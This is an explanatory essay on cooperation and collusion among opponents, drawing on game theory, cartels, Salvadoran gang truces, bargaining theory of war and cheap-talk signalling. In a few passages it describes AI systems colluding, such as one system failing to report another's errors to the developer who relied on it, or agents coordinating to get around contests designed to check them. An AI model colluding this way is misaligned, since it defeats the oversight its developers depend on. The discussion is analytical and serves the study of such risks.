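# Cooperation and collusion among agents with conflicting goals

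## What it means to cooperate with an opponent

People, firms, states, criminal groups and AI systems often cooperate with parties they would cheat or fight if they stood to gain. On 26 March 2016, the leaders of El Salvador's two main gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, announced a pact to stay out of each other's territory and stop attacking each other's members. *Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero and colleagues, 2024) reports that they negotiated it without a government intermediary. The gangs had been killing each other over who could extort which businesses, no court would enforce a promise between them, and neither had much reason to trust the other.

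Most of the tools for explaining such arrangements come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists have long used it to study cartels, which are groups of sellers, legal or criminal, that agree on prices or territories instead of competing. Computer scientists now use it to study AI systems that deal with one another while serving different owners or pursuing different goals.

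### Conflict, coordination and the mixture

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's best choice depends on what it expects the others to choose. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, the payoffs always add up to the same total, so whatever one player gains the other loses. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, put zero-sum games at one end of a scale and pure coordination at the other. In pure coordination, the players rank every outcome identically and only need to match their actions, like two people who have lost each other in a city and are trying to meet. Schelling called everything in between a "mixed-motive game", in which the players share some interests and oppose each other on others. "Mixed" describes the relation between the players, each of whom may have clear preferences.

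Schelling illustrated pure conflict, pure coordination and mixed motives with one story. Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty are on separate trains, unable to communicate, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is pure conflict. If both win when they get off at the same station, whichever it is, the game is pure coordination. If both win only when they get off at the same station, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty wins more at another, their motives are mixed, because they both gain from choosing the same station but prefer different ones. In general, a game has mixed motives if the players rank one pair of outcomes the same way and another pair differently.

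Schelling argued that even war is not pure conflict unless it is a war of complete extermination, because both sides usually prefer some outcomes to mutual ruin. Winning therefore means doing well by one's own standards, which a party can do while its adversary also does well. A strike that bankrupts the employer, for example, is not a success for the union. The idea now looks elementary, but in a preface to the 1980 edition of his book, Schelling recalled that John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former British defence minister, admitted he had not grasped it until he read the book. Strachey had known that enemies could have common interests but had assumed that those interests could be separated from the conflict.

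In the background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, which Schelling shared, the committee credited him with stressing that almost all decisions involving several people mix conflict with common interest. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) consider the simplest games, in which two players have two options each and only the order in which they rank the four outcomes matters. There are 144 distinct games of this kind, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Dafoe and colleagues also believe that pure conflict is rare in real life, but the count doesn't establish this because it covers possible games rather than actual situations.

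They have two better arguments. The first is that pure conflict is fragile, because if either player can benefit the other by giving something up, the two may have something to trade. Schelling had made a similar point about threats and compensation. The second is that once a third player enters, some pair will typically have an opportunity to cooperate, if only against the third. Two opponents may therefore share no interest except in what they can take from somebody else.

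### The prisoner's dilemma

Common interest does not guarantee cooperation. The standard demonstration is the prisoner's dilemma, which two scientists at the RAND Corporation invented in about 1950. In the original story, two prisoners must each decide whether to inform on the other or stay silent, without knowing the other's choice. Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) uses the following payoffs, in dollars. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

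| | B keeps the bargain | B betrays |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the bargain | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A betrays | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the bargain, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by betraying. If B betrays, A gets 0 by keeping the bargain and 1 by betraying. A gets more by betraying in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. B faces the same choice and reaches the same conclusion, so both betray and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

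Trust does not remove the incentive to betray. A gains 1 by betraying if it is certain that B will also betray, and 2 if it is certain that B will be honest, so trusting B makes betrayal more profitable. Exchanging promises beforehand does not help either if the promises leave the payoffs in the table unchanged.

Mutual betrayal is the game's only equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random among their options. An equilibrium is a prediction of where self-interested players could settle, and it may not be good for them.

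The players don't have to disagree about much, either. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that jointly provide a service only as good as its weaker half. Each agent picks a quality level from 0 to 7. It then receives the lower of the two levels, plus a bonus of 4 if it picked the lower level or 2 if they tied. If both pick 7, each receives 9, but an agent that drops to 6 receives 6 + 4 = 10. If both pick 6, each receives 8, and an agent that drops to 5 receives 9. An agent can gain this way from any tie above 0, and the only equilibrium is for both to pick 0, where each receives 2 and neither can gain by moving. A bonus of 4 is significant on a scale of 7, but quality also falls to 0 on a scale of 1,000, where the agents want almost exactly the same thing.

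All of this concerns a single round. Opponents who expect to meet again also weigh later payoffs, and how much those count depends on each party's discount factor. This is a number from 0 to 1 that reflects both how much the party values the next round relative to this one and how likely a next round is. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round counts as 2.7 today, and a payoff of 3 in the round after that counts as 2.43. If the factor is high enough, later payoffs can make it worthwhile to keep a bargain now.

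With more than two parties, coalitions matter too. A coalition is a group that acts together, though members or subgroups may leave for a better offer. If three gangs share a city equally, any two may conclude that they would do better with half each. Cooperative game theory studies coalitions on the assumption that members can enforce their agreements. Conitzer and Oesterheld work mainly with noncooperative game theory, which makes no such assumption. They admit that the names are confusing, since they want to explain cooperation. Noncooperative game theory also suits gangs and price-fixers, who must do any enforcing themselves.

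### When cooperation is collusion

Collusion involves a third party, who does not appear in the two-player payoff table. It is cooperation between parties at the expense of someone outside the agreement who relied on them to compete with or check one another. Shoppers, for example, rely on rival shops to undercut each other, an examiner relies on candidates to work alone, and the developer of an AI system may rely on a second system to report the first one's errors. Footballers on the same team who pass the ball and score harm the other team, but they are not colluding against it, because it never relied on them to get in each other's way. A striker who arranges the score with the opposing goalkeeper colludes against everyone who bet on the match believing it was honest.

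Researchers disagree about what else the definition of collusion should include. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) find no universal definition, but they report that people generally mean secretive cooperation at others' expense, and that the classic cases also break some law, rule or ethical standard. Secrecy and rule-breaking fit price-fixing well but fit some other cases poorly. The Salvadoran gangs announced their pact publicly, yet it still harms shopkeepers if it gives the two gangs more time to extort them. Hammond and colleagues point out that existing law may not yet cover AI systems that collude, and they doubt that anyone can ascribe an intent to collude to a simple trading algorithm. Secrecy, illegality and intent are useful evidence of collusion, but a definition that required them would miss cases with the same structure and the same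 victims.

Collusion requires cooperation. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects to an earlier paper that applied the word "collusion" to a market in which one seller behaves non-competitively while the other competes. Buyers may well overpay in such a market, but high prices alone do not show that anyone colluded. The second seller is competing, as buyers relied on it to do, and Hartline is right that a term shared by lawyers and computer scientists should not cover this case.

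A more basic objection is that collusion is only cooperation that somebody dislikes. Hammond and colleagues come close to accepting this when they define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) likewise describes collusion as undesired cooperative behaviour. If collusion meant nothing more than this, calling something collusion would express disapproval without describing anything, and nobody could look for collusion without first deciding what they wanted.

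However, whether cooperation is collusion does not depend on whether people dislike it. The losing football team dislikes its opponents' good passing, which is not collusion. Axelrod describes frontline soldiers in the First World War who disobeyed their high commands by holding their fire as long as the enemy did the same. The commanders relied on those soldiers to fight each other and were harmed by the arrangement. The soldiers therefore colluded by the definition above, yet most people who hear the story side with them. Whether a third party exists, whether it relied on a rivalry, and whether the agreement harms it are questions of fact. Two people can agree on the answers and still disagree about whether to welcome the agreement.

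The objection is right on a narrower point, that facts do not settle which rivalries deserve protection. Dafoe and colleagues list forms of cooperation that productive societies forbid, such as students sharing answers in an exam, firms coordinating their prices, and peer reviewers asking authors for payment in exchange for a favourable review. Each prohibition rests on a judgement that the rivalry or the check does more good than the cooperation would, and such judgements can change. With AI, the person who makes the judgement often also built the arrangement. *Collusion is a major concern*, a note on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, describes collusion as agents coordinating to get around adversarial payoffs, meaning a contest that someone else designed for them. The designer's reliance on such a contest is usually clear, because the contest has no other purpose.

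### Cartels, treaties and truces

A payoff table leaves out third parties, so the same table can describe a cartel or a peace treaty. In one of Axelrod's examples, two industrial countries would both gain if both removed their trade barriers, yet each does better by keeping its own barriers whatever the other does. If they cooperate, importers and consumers in both countries stand to gain as well. The two prisoners face the same incentives, but they cooperate by staying silent, which works against the police and whoever they robbed. To distinguish such cases, one has to look beyond the players' incentives to who else is affected and what those people were counting on.

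Cooperation between opponents can harm outsiders who rely on the conflict, as a cartel harms customers who were counting on competition. It can also help outsiders who don't, such as civilians near a front line who are spared by a treaty.

A truce between gangs can both help and harm outsiders, even the same person. A shopkeeper on a contested street gains if the shooting stops. But Brown and colleagues point out that the shopkeeper may also lose, since a truce lets each gang shift men and attention from fighting its rival to collecting extortion. They also note an argument that peace should reduce extortion if gangs extort mainly to pay for their wars. It is unclear from theory whether a truce raises or lowers extortion.

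Brown and colleagues compare the gangs' pact to the collusive agreements that firms make, but the comparison is imperfect in one respect. A shopper can go to a cheaper shop, whereas a Salvadoran business generally pays whichever gang holds the street. At most, businesses could rely on the gangs to keep each other busy, which was a weak check on extortion. The leaders who signed the pact set out to remove that check, using a 12-member coordinating committee to maintain exclusive territories.

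### What any such agreement needs

The parties to a treaty, cartel or truce need a division of the gains that each prefers to having no agreement, and if several divisions qualify, they must settle on one. That choice doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because the only bargain gives each player 3. In the mixed version of their game, Holmes and Moriarty have two stations to choose from and prefer different ones.

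To cooperate, opponents also need information they can believe. Dafoe and colleagues use the game of Chicken to illustrate the problem. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. One driver can announce that he will not turn, but the other can pretend not to have heard or not to believe him, so they may still crash even if they can talk freely. An opponent has a motive to exaggerate its strength, patience and other options, and everyone knows this.

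Each party then needs a reason to keep its word once the other has kept its own. With the payoffs in the table above, a certain penalty of 3 for betrayal would be enough. A lone betrayer would get 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 for keeping the bargain. If both betrayed, each would get −2 instead of 1, which is less than the victim's 0. Keeping the bargain would therefore be the dominant choice. Courts impose such penalties on people who break lawful contracts, but not on cartel members who break their agreements with each other.

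Finally, the agreement has to withstand better offers and outside pressure. Dafoe and colleagues similarly list understanding, communication, commitment and institutions as requirements for cooperation. Institutions here are the rules and social structures that support cooperation, from informal norms to legal systems. Formal institutions often work against parties that collude. The police can change the prisoners' payoffs by raising the reward for informing, or lengthening the sentence for staying silent, until one of them talks. A rival can likewise offer one member of a coalition more than it gets from its partners for staying.

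## Why opponents usually have a deal to make, and why they miss it

Parties who want different things often find it easier to strike a bargain than parties who want the same thing. Suppose A and B both claim a port and some farmland. A values the port at 80 and the farmland at 20, while B values the port at 20 and the farmland at 80. If they split each one equally, each party gets 40 + 10 = 50. If A takes the port and B takes the farmland, each gets 80. If both had valued the port at 80 and the farmland at 20, their payoffs would have added up to 100 however they divided things, making the game zero-sum.

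Opponents who want exactly the same thing can still have a deal to make if fighting over it is expensive.

### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B claim a single territory worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A would win with probability 0.6, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 whoever wins. A therefore expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A prefers any share above 50 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 30, so both prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70. These splits form the bargaining range, the set of divisions that every party prefers to no agreement. The range is 20 wide because the two sides together save 20 by not fighting.

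Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, proved a general version. If the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B, then both prefer splitting the prize to fighting whenever A's share is between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. His proof assumes that a true probability of victory exists, that the prize can be finely divided, and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

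A state may well expect to gain from a war, but it would gain more by getting the same result without fighting. Fearon was arguing against a common view among historians and political scientists that many wars happen because both sides want them. The lack of a world government explains why states can attack each other, but not why they would choose a war that is worse for both of them than a settlement. Baliga and Sjöström (2013), in *Bargaining and War*, trace this puzzle to the Coase theorem, an economic result suggesting that rational parties who negotiate freely will not waste anything they could share. The theorem holds only under certain assumptions, including complete information and no limits on side payments.

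Most rivals avoid war. Lake and Wan (2025) point out that scholars long studied mainly the wars that occurred, and saw how rare war was only when they counted every pair of states that could have fought. Conflict researcher Christopher Blattman makes a similar point about 1914 in the Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen*. In the preceding fifteen years, European leaders had got through a British-French standoff in Sudan, Austria's seizure of Bosnia and two Balkan wars without a war across the continent. Any explanation that stresses these leaders' nationalism and poor judgement must also explain why the earlier crises didn't lead to such a war. The rarity of war suggests looking for what prevents a settlement, as well as what the parties disagree about. It doesn't prove that rivals bargained their way out of war, since some pairs had little to fight about.

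### Nash's solution

Within the bargaining range, A and B are back in a zero-sum game. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to predict where they would settle. He did not model offers and counter-offers. Instead he listed conditions that a settlement between rational parties should meet, and proved that only one settlement meets them all. The conditions concern the parties' payoffs, which Nash calls utilities:

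- Efficiency: the parties do not choose an agreement if another available one is better for both.
- Symmetry: if the two parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose a certain agreement, they still choose it after losing options that they were not going to take.
- Independence of scale: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the agreement. Nash built this condition into his definition of utility.

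Let *u*A and *u*B be the parties' utilities from an agreement, and *d*A and *d*B their utilities if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises

(*u*A − *d*A) × (*u*B − *d*B),

where neither party does worse than it would without an agreement. In the territorial dispute, if A's share is *x*, A gains *x* − 50 by settling and B gains (100 − *x*) − 30 = 70 − *x*. The product is largest at *x* = 60, where each side gains 10 and the product is 100. At *x* = 65 the gains are 15 and 5, and the product is only 75. Nash's solution is therefore to give A 60 and B 40.

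The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the agreement with the largest product gives each party a gain of 1. No available agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. All the options therefore fit inside a larger symmetric set of points whose gains add up to at most 2. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the solution for the larger set, and by independence of irrelevant alternatives it remains the solution when the extra options are removed.

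In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter household objects. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. By their own valuations, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. Bill gives up the ball even though he values it at 2 and Jack values it at only 1. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would fall to 56. With money, Bill could keep the ball and pay Jack instead, and Nash shows that they would then make equal profits.

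The solution is not a moral standard of fairness. If fighting cost A 30 instead of 10, A would expect 30 from a fight, the range would run from 30 to 70, and the solution would give each side 50. A would get 10 less because war would be more costly for it, even though no war takes place. Nash assumed that the parties bargain equally well and know each other's preferences exactly. In his 1950 model, neither can hurt the other without its consent, so using a war as the alternative to agreement stretches the model. The calculation still works if both sides know the war's costs and odds.

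Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, found a different set of four conditions, which select the agreement that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Here A and B could each gain at most 20, so this solution is also 60 to 40. In less regular cases the two solutions differ, and each party can defend the one that favours it.

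### Private information

The bargaining range does not help if the parties cannot tell where it lies. Private information is something relevant to a deal that one party knows and the other does not. Suppose A is either weak, and would win with probability 0.6 as before, or strong, and would win with probability 0.8. A knows which it is, but B doesn't. B makes one final offer, and A either accepts it or fights. A weak A accepts an offer of 50. A strong A expects 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from fighting and will not take less.

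If B offers 70, A accepts whether it is weak or strong, and B keeps 30. If B offers 50, a weak A accepts and B keeps 50, but a strong A fights and B expects 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Let *q* be the probability that A is weak. The low offer brings B 50*q* + 10(1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 30 whenever *q* is above one half. If *q* is 0.6, B expects 34 from the low offer, so given what B knows, it is sensible to make that offer despite a 40% risk of war. If A turns out to be strong, the two sides fight even though both would have preferred any deal that gave A between 70 and 90.

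Simply announcing that it is strong does not help A. A weak A would gain 20 if B believed the same announcement, so B should ignore it. Fearon proves that in a model of this kind, announcements that do not directly affect either side's payoff change neither the demand nor the risk of war, provided the side making the demand does not choose it at random.

He gives the Russo-Japanese war of 1904 as an example. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at one half if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much their own army had improved. Sharing this might have brought Russian concessions, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of their troops. Revealing its plans would also have reduced Japan's chance of winning. In the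 territorial dispute, such disagreement can rule out a deal. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A demands at least 50 out of 100 and B at least 60, so no division satisfies both.

In the example with the final offer, a mediator could prevent the war by proposing 70 for A and 30 for B, with fighting as the only alternative. Neither side would do better by fighting, whether A is weak or strong. This fails if A's possible strengths are further apart. Suppose a strong A would win with probability 0.95 and so demands 85. If there is still a 60% chance that A is weak, B expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−5) = 16 from fighting. A procedure that never led to war would have to give a weak A as much as a strong one on average, since otherwise the weak A would imitate the strong one. A would therefore have to get at least 85 and B at least 16, which adds up to 101 when there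 is only 100 to divide.

Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, prove that under fairly weak conditions no bargaining procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace. They also find that doubt about the other side's strength is a much greater obstacle to peace than doubt about its costs. The territorial dispute suggests why. If both sides know that A would win with probability 0.6 and are unsure only about each other's costs, both do better with a 60–40 split than by fighting, however low those costs are.

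### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The best-known result about bargaining with private information comes from *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983). A seller has one object and one possible buyer, and each privately knows what the object is worth to them. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within some range, and the ranges overlap, so it is not certain in advance who values the object more. Both care only about their average gain, either may refuse to take part, and nobody else puts in money. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

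The buyer gains by understating the object's value, and the seller by overstating it. Each will be honest only if telling the truth leaves them at least as well off as lying. Suppose both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. Counting cases with no worthwhile sale as zero, trade could create an average gain of about $16.67. For both to be honest, the buyer and the seller would each have to receive that whole amount on average, so an outsider would have to add another $16.67. More complicated bargaining rules do not help, because one could get the same results under any rules by asking both parties for their true values and then making the moves they would have made.

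Without a subsidy, the best they can do is trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. In one procedure that achieves this, both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at $40 asks for about $52, and a buyer who values it at $60 offers about $48. They fail to trade, although a price of $50 would have given each a gain of $10.

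The theorem still allows most of the gains from trade. Under this procedure, about 44% of worthwhile sales fail, but they are the least valuable ones, so the parties capture about 84% of the possible gains. More generally, *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that private information need not destroy more than half of the gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

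The theorem also has exceptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a seller who values an object at either 1 or 4 and a buyer who values it at either 0 or 3. If the price is fixed at 2 and either may refuse, they trade exactly when the buyer values the object more. A fixed price also works when both parties know a price that is above any value the seller might have and below any value the buyer might have. The theorem therefore shows only that some opponents with secrets will miss a deal under the conditions it states.

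Private information also leaves some wars unexplained. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually knew their enemies well. Fearon (2021) partly answers this with a model in which wars over private information about military capability can last a long time even if the two sides keep exchanging offers. Powell's other example is harder to explain by private information. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while they were unsure how much he wanted. By 1939 Britain was more confident that it knew, and this better information brought war closer, because Britain concluded that it would rather fight than satisfy him.

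### Promises that one side will later want to break

A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself. Suppose the territory is worth 100 now and its future benefits are worth another 400 today. A's chance of winning a fight is 0.6 now but will rise to 0.9. A fight still costs each side 10, and the winner keeps the territory for good.

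If B fights now, it expects 0.4 × 500 − 10 = 190. If it keeps the peace, A can give it at most 100 now. Once A has grown stronger, B can expect only 0.1 × 400 − 10 = 30 from a fight, so if A makes the later offers, it doesn't have to give B more than 30. B therefore gets at most 130 from peace and does better to attack.

Both sides know all of this, and both would prefer a binding promise. A expects 0.6 × 500 − 10 = 290 from a war now. A promise to give B 200 in total would leave A with 300, so both would gain 10. But even if A handed over 100 at once, it would still owe 100 in the future, when it could get 0.9 × 400 − 10 = 350 by fighting and only 300 by keeping its word. Letting B make the later offers would not help much, because A would still refuse less than 350, leaving B with at most 50 in the future and 150 in all.

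Powell derives a general condition for such breakdowns. The two sides fight if the amount the rising side can secure by force grows by more than they together save by keeping the peace. Here A can secure 290 now and 350 later, an increase of 60, while peace saves the two sides only 20.

Fearon stresses that B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack by A. He sees the same worry in Germany's willingness to risk war in 1914. German and Austrian leaders expected Russia to grow stronger and press harder in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise, and Fearon thinks it would not have been worth proposing. He claims only that this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

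The rising side may have good reason to hold itself back. If A could keep its later chance of winning down to 0.75, B would do as well from peace as from war. European powers once expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too, and Fearon interprets this practice as such restraint. A party can also do as criminals sometimes do and hand over a hostage, meaning anything of value that it loses if it breaks its word.

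An advantage to striking first can also create a commitment problem, just as a change in power over time can. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A then needs 65 to refrain from attacking and B needs 45, so no division of the 100 at stake satisfies both. Fearon compares such rivals to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again does not restrain them, because the one who is killed cannot retaliate. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often removes every workable settlement between states, but it can narrow the range of settlements and make other problems harder to solve.

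The thing in dispute may itself be a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give up small islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns believed he would use them to demand more. Both governments seem to have wanted to avoid the war that followed.

### Prizes that seem impossible to divide

Fearon also considers stakes that cannot be divided, such as a throne that only A or B can have. There may then be no split within the range, but the parties can usually trade money or concessions on other matters, and if they cannot, they can draw lots. Fearon cites evidence that Mafia bosses avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

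Powell goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. A lottery that awards the territory to A with probability 0.6 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. War offers the same odds but is worth only 50 to A and 30 to B. So a deal exists even when the prize can't be divided, if the loser will accept the result of the lottery.

### Leaders, revenge and misjudgement

Blattman adds three causes of war to private information and commitment problems: unchecked interests, intangible incentives and misperceptions (Wiblin and Harris, 2022, *Chris Blattman on the five reasons wars happen*). Each arises when a different assumption of the model above fails.

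Leaders with unchecked interests do not bear all the losses from a war. If A's leader bears none of them, a fight is worth 60 to him instead of 50, and the range of possible deals shrinks to between 60 and 70. A deal is still possible, but if the war also brings him a private benefit worth 15, such as a firmer hold on office, he will demand 75, which is more than B will concede. This can happen even if the leader is perfectly rational, because a state or gang does not act as one person. Jackson (2009) also lists this cause and adds one missing from Blattman's list: when three or more parties bargain, some coalition may be able to block every possible agreement.

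Intangible incentives include revenge, glory and ideals. If A values hurting B at 25, a fight that was worth 50 becomes worth 75, and again no split satisfies both. A can still be calculating correctly. Fearon's argument assumes that nobody enjoys fighting for its own sake, and a taste for vengeance violates that assumption. Ideals can work similarly. Blattman's example is the Ukrainians' refusal to accept serious limits on their sovereignty, even when they seemed militarily weak.

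Misperception is a departure from rationality. Two perfectly rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate of who would win, so Fearon counts a disagreement as rational only if they have different information. He also reports evidence that does not fit the rational account well. If leaders reasoned as his model supposes, an adversary's refusal to back down should sometimes make them less confident of winning, but he knew of no international crisis in which leaders clearly drew that inference.

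Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, in *Understanding criminal organizations*, apply the same five causes to the gangs of Medellín, where a gang leader may ignore the harm his war does to others and where a bargaining forum run by larger criminal groups helps keep the peace. The list's breadth is a weakness, because anyone looking back at a war can probably find at least one of the five causes, and Blattman gives all five some role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The list is more useful with a comparison that could turn out either way, such as whether a shift in power is larger than what the parties save by not fighting.

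Misperception also leads people to miss good deals when nobody is threatening to fight. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that people often settle for an outcome that is worse for both sides than another readily available. *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2017) describes a negotiation over eight issues, on two of which both sides wanted the same thing, and reports that 39% of pairs still failed to agree on the outcome they both preferred for at least one of those two.

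*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found in two studies that most negotiators begin by assuming that the other side's interests are completely opposed to their own. Two people who made that assumption about the port and the farmland might split both in half and get 50 each. Negotiators in the studies who discovered the other side's real interests usually did so within the first few minutes, and they earned more than those who found out later.

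## How opponents share information they have reason to distrust

The easiest way to learn what another party wants or knows is to ask, but an opponent may gain by lying. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it uses no resources and nobody can check it. Cheap talk conveyed nothing in the territorial dispute, because A wanted B to think A was strong whether or not it was. It works well for the port and the farmland. B can believe A's claim to care more about the port, because if A cared more about the farmland, it would only hurt itself by making that claim.

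### How much cheap talk can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies cases where one party knows something, the other must act on it, and they only partly agree on the best action. Suppose A and B are allies against a common enemy. A's scouts have learned the enemy's strength, *s*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A sends B a message, and B then decides how many troops, *t*, to contribute. B wants to match the enemy's strength, so its loss is (*t* − *s*)². A wants B to carry more of the burden, so A's loss is (*t* − *s* − *b*)², where *b* is A's bias. If *b* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.5, B wants to send 0.5 and A wants B to send 0.6.

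If B took A's figures at face value, A would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. B might subtract 0.1 from every report, but then A would report 0.7. Whatever discount B applies, A gains by exaggerating a little more, so no exact report is credible.

A rougher report can be credible. Suppose A says only that the enemy is "weak", meaning below 0.3, or "strong", meaning above it. If B believes this, it sends the average for the reported range, which is 0.15 for "weak" and 0.65 for "strong". If the true strength is 0.2, A wants B to send 0.3. A tells the truth, because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. A would like to exaggerate slightly, but it can only exaggerate by saying "strong", which would make B send far more troops than A wants. At a strength of exactly 0.3, A wants B to send 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so A is indifferent between the two messages.

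The dividing line has to be at 0.3. If it were at some other point *x*, B would send *x*/2 or (1 + *x*)/2, and the midpoint of these is *x*/2 + 1/4. A is honest on both sides of the line only if the midpoint equals *x* + *b*, which is what A wants when the strength is exactly *x*. This gives

*x* = 1/2 − 2*b*,

or 0.3 when *b* is 0.1. When *b* reaches 1/4, the line reaches 0, and A would never admit that the enemy is weak. B then ignores A and sends 0.5.

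With a bias of 0.1, A cannot use three messages. The same calculation shows that each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it, which here is 0.4. Even if the lowest range had almost no length, three ranges would need a total length of 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and only 1 is available. In general, *n* messages are possible only if 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

| A's bias | Most messages B can believe | B's average loss, compared with knowing nothing |
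|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 100% |

As conflict between opponents grows, their honest statements become less precise long before honest communication stops. An opponent's vague statement may be evasive, but it may also be the most precise one the listener has any reason to believe.

A's temptation to exaggerate also hurts A. With a bias of 0.1, its average loss is 0.093 if it tells B nothing and 0.041 if it uses two messages. The loss would fall to 0.01 if A could commit to reporting the exact figure, so A has a commitment problem as well.

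Sobel and Crawford prove that honest communication in models of this kind always takes the form of such ranges. Under some further assumptions, if both parties judge before the sender learns the facts, they prefer the version with the most messages. They may not reach it, because if B ignores everything A says, A has no reason to say anything informative, and B is then right to ignore it. The table gives upper limits for a single exchange in which B cannot check what A says.

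### Costly signals and evidence

Opponents can convey more through costly signals, which are actions whose benefits outweigh their burdens for an honest party but not for a liar. Social Science Bites' *Diego Gambetta on Signaling Theory* (2021) traces the idea to the economist Michael Spence, who asked how employers can identify productive applicants, and to Amotz Zahavi, who studied animal behaviour.

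Suppose employers pay 100 to people they believe are productive and 60 to everyone else. Earning a degree takes effort equivalent to 20 in pay for a productive applicant and 50 for an unproductive one. A productive applicant gets a degree because it leaves them with 80 rather than 60. An unproductive applicant doesn't, because it would leave them with only 50. Employers can therefore rely on the degree even if it taught the applicant nothing useful. If the effort were equivalent to 20 for everyone, everyone would get a degree and employers would learn nothing from it. The degree is reliable because earning one takes more effort for applicants who would use it to deceive employers than for those who are honest.

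Gambetta, a sociologist who studies the Mafia, argues that a man who can prove he is tough may settle a dispute without a fight, which is less harmful for both sides. But some signals are too hard for honest people to send. Gambetta studied how taxi drivers in New York decide which passengers are safe, and found that even Black drivers would not pick up young Black people. Those who only wanted a ride had no practical way to prove it before the taxi drove on.

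Another solution is evidence that the listener can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from models of "persuasion" or "verifiable disclosure", in which a party can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Grossman and Milgrom began this line of theory in 1981. Suppose a seller can prove the quality of its goods, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If buyers assumed that silent sellers averaged 50, every seller above 50 would show its proof. Those who remained silent would then average 25, so every seller above 25 would show its proof too, and so on until only the worst had nothing to gain by showing it. Buyers can therefore treat silence as a sign of low quality.

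This argument assumes that the seller loses nothing by showing proof and that buyers know the seller has it. The first condition often doesn't hold between opponents. In 1904, for example, Japan would have reduced its chance of winning the war by revealing its plans.

Threats can also come with their own evidence. Gambetta tells of a Canadian researcher who announced plans to study the Mafia. Someone broke into the researcher's car and stole some dirty laundry, then returned it a few days later, washed and ironed, with a note that said "Goodbye". Anyone could have written the note, but the laundry proved that the sender could find the researcher and get at their belongings.

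### The Sugar Institute

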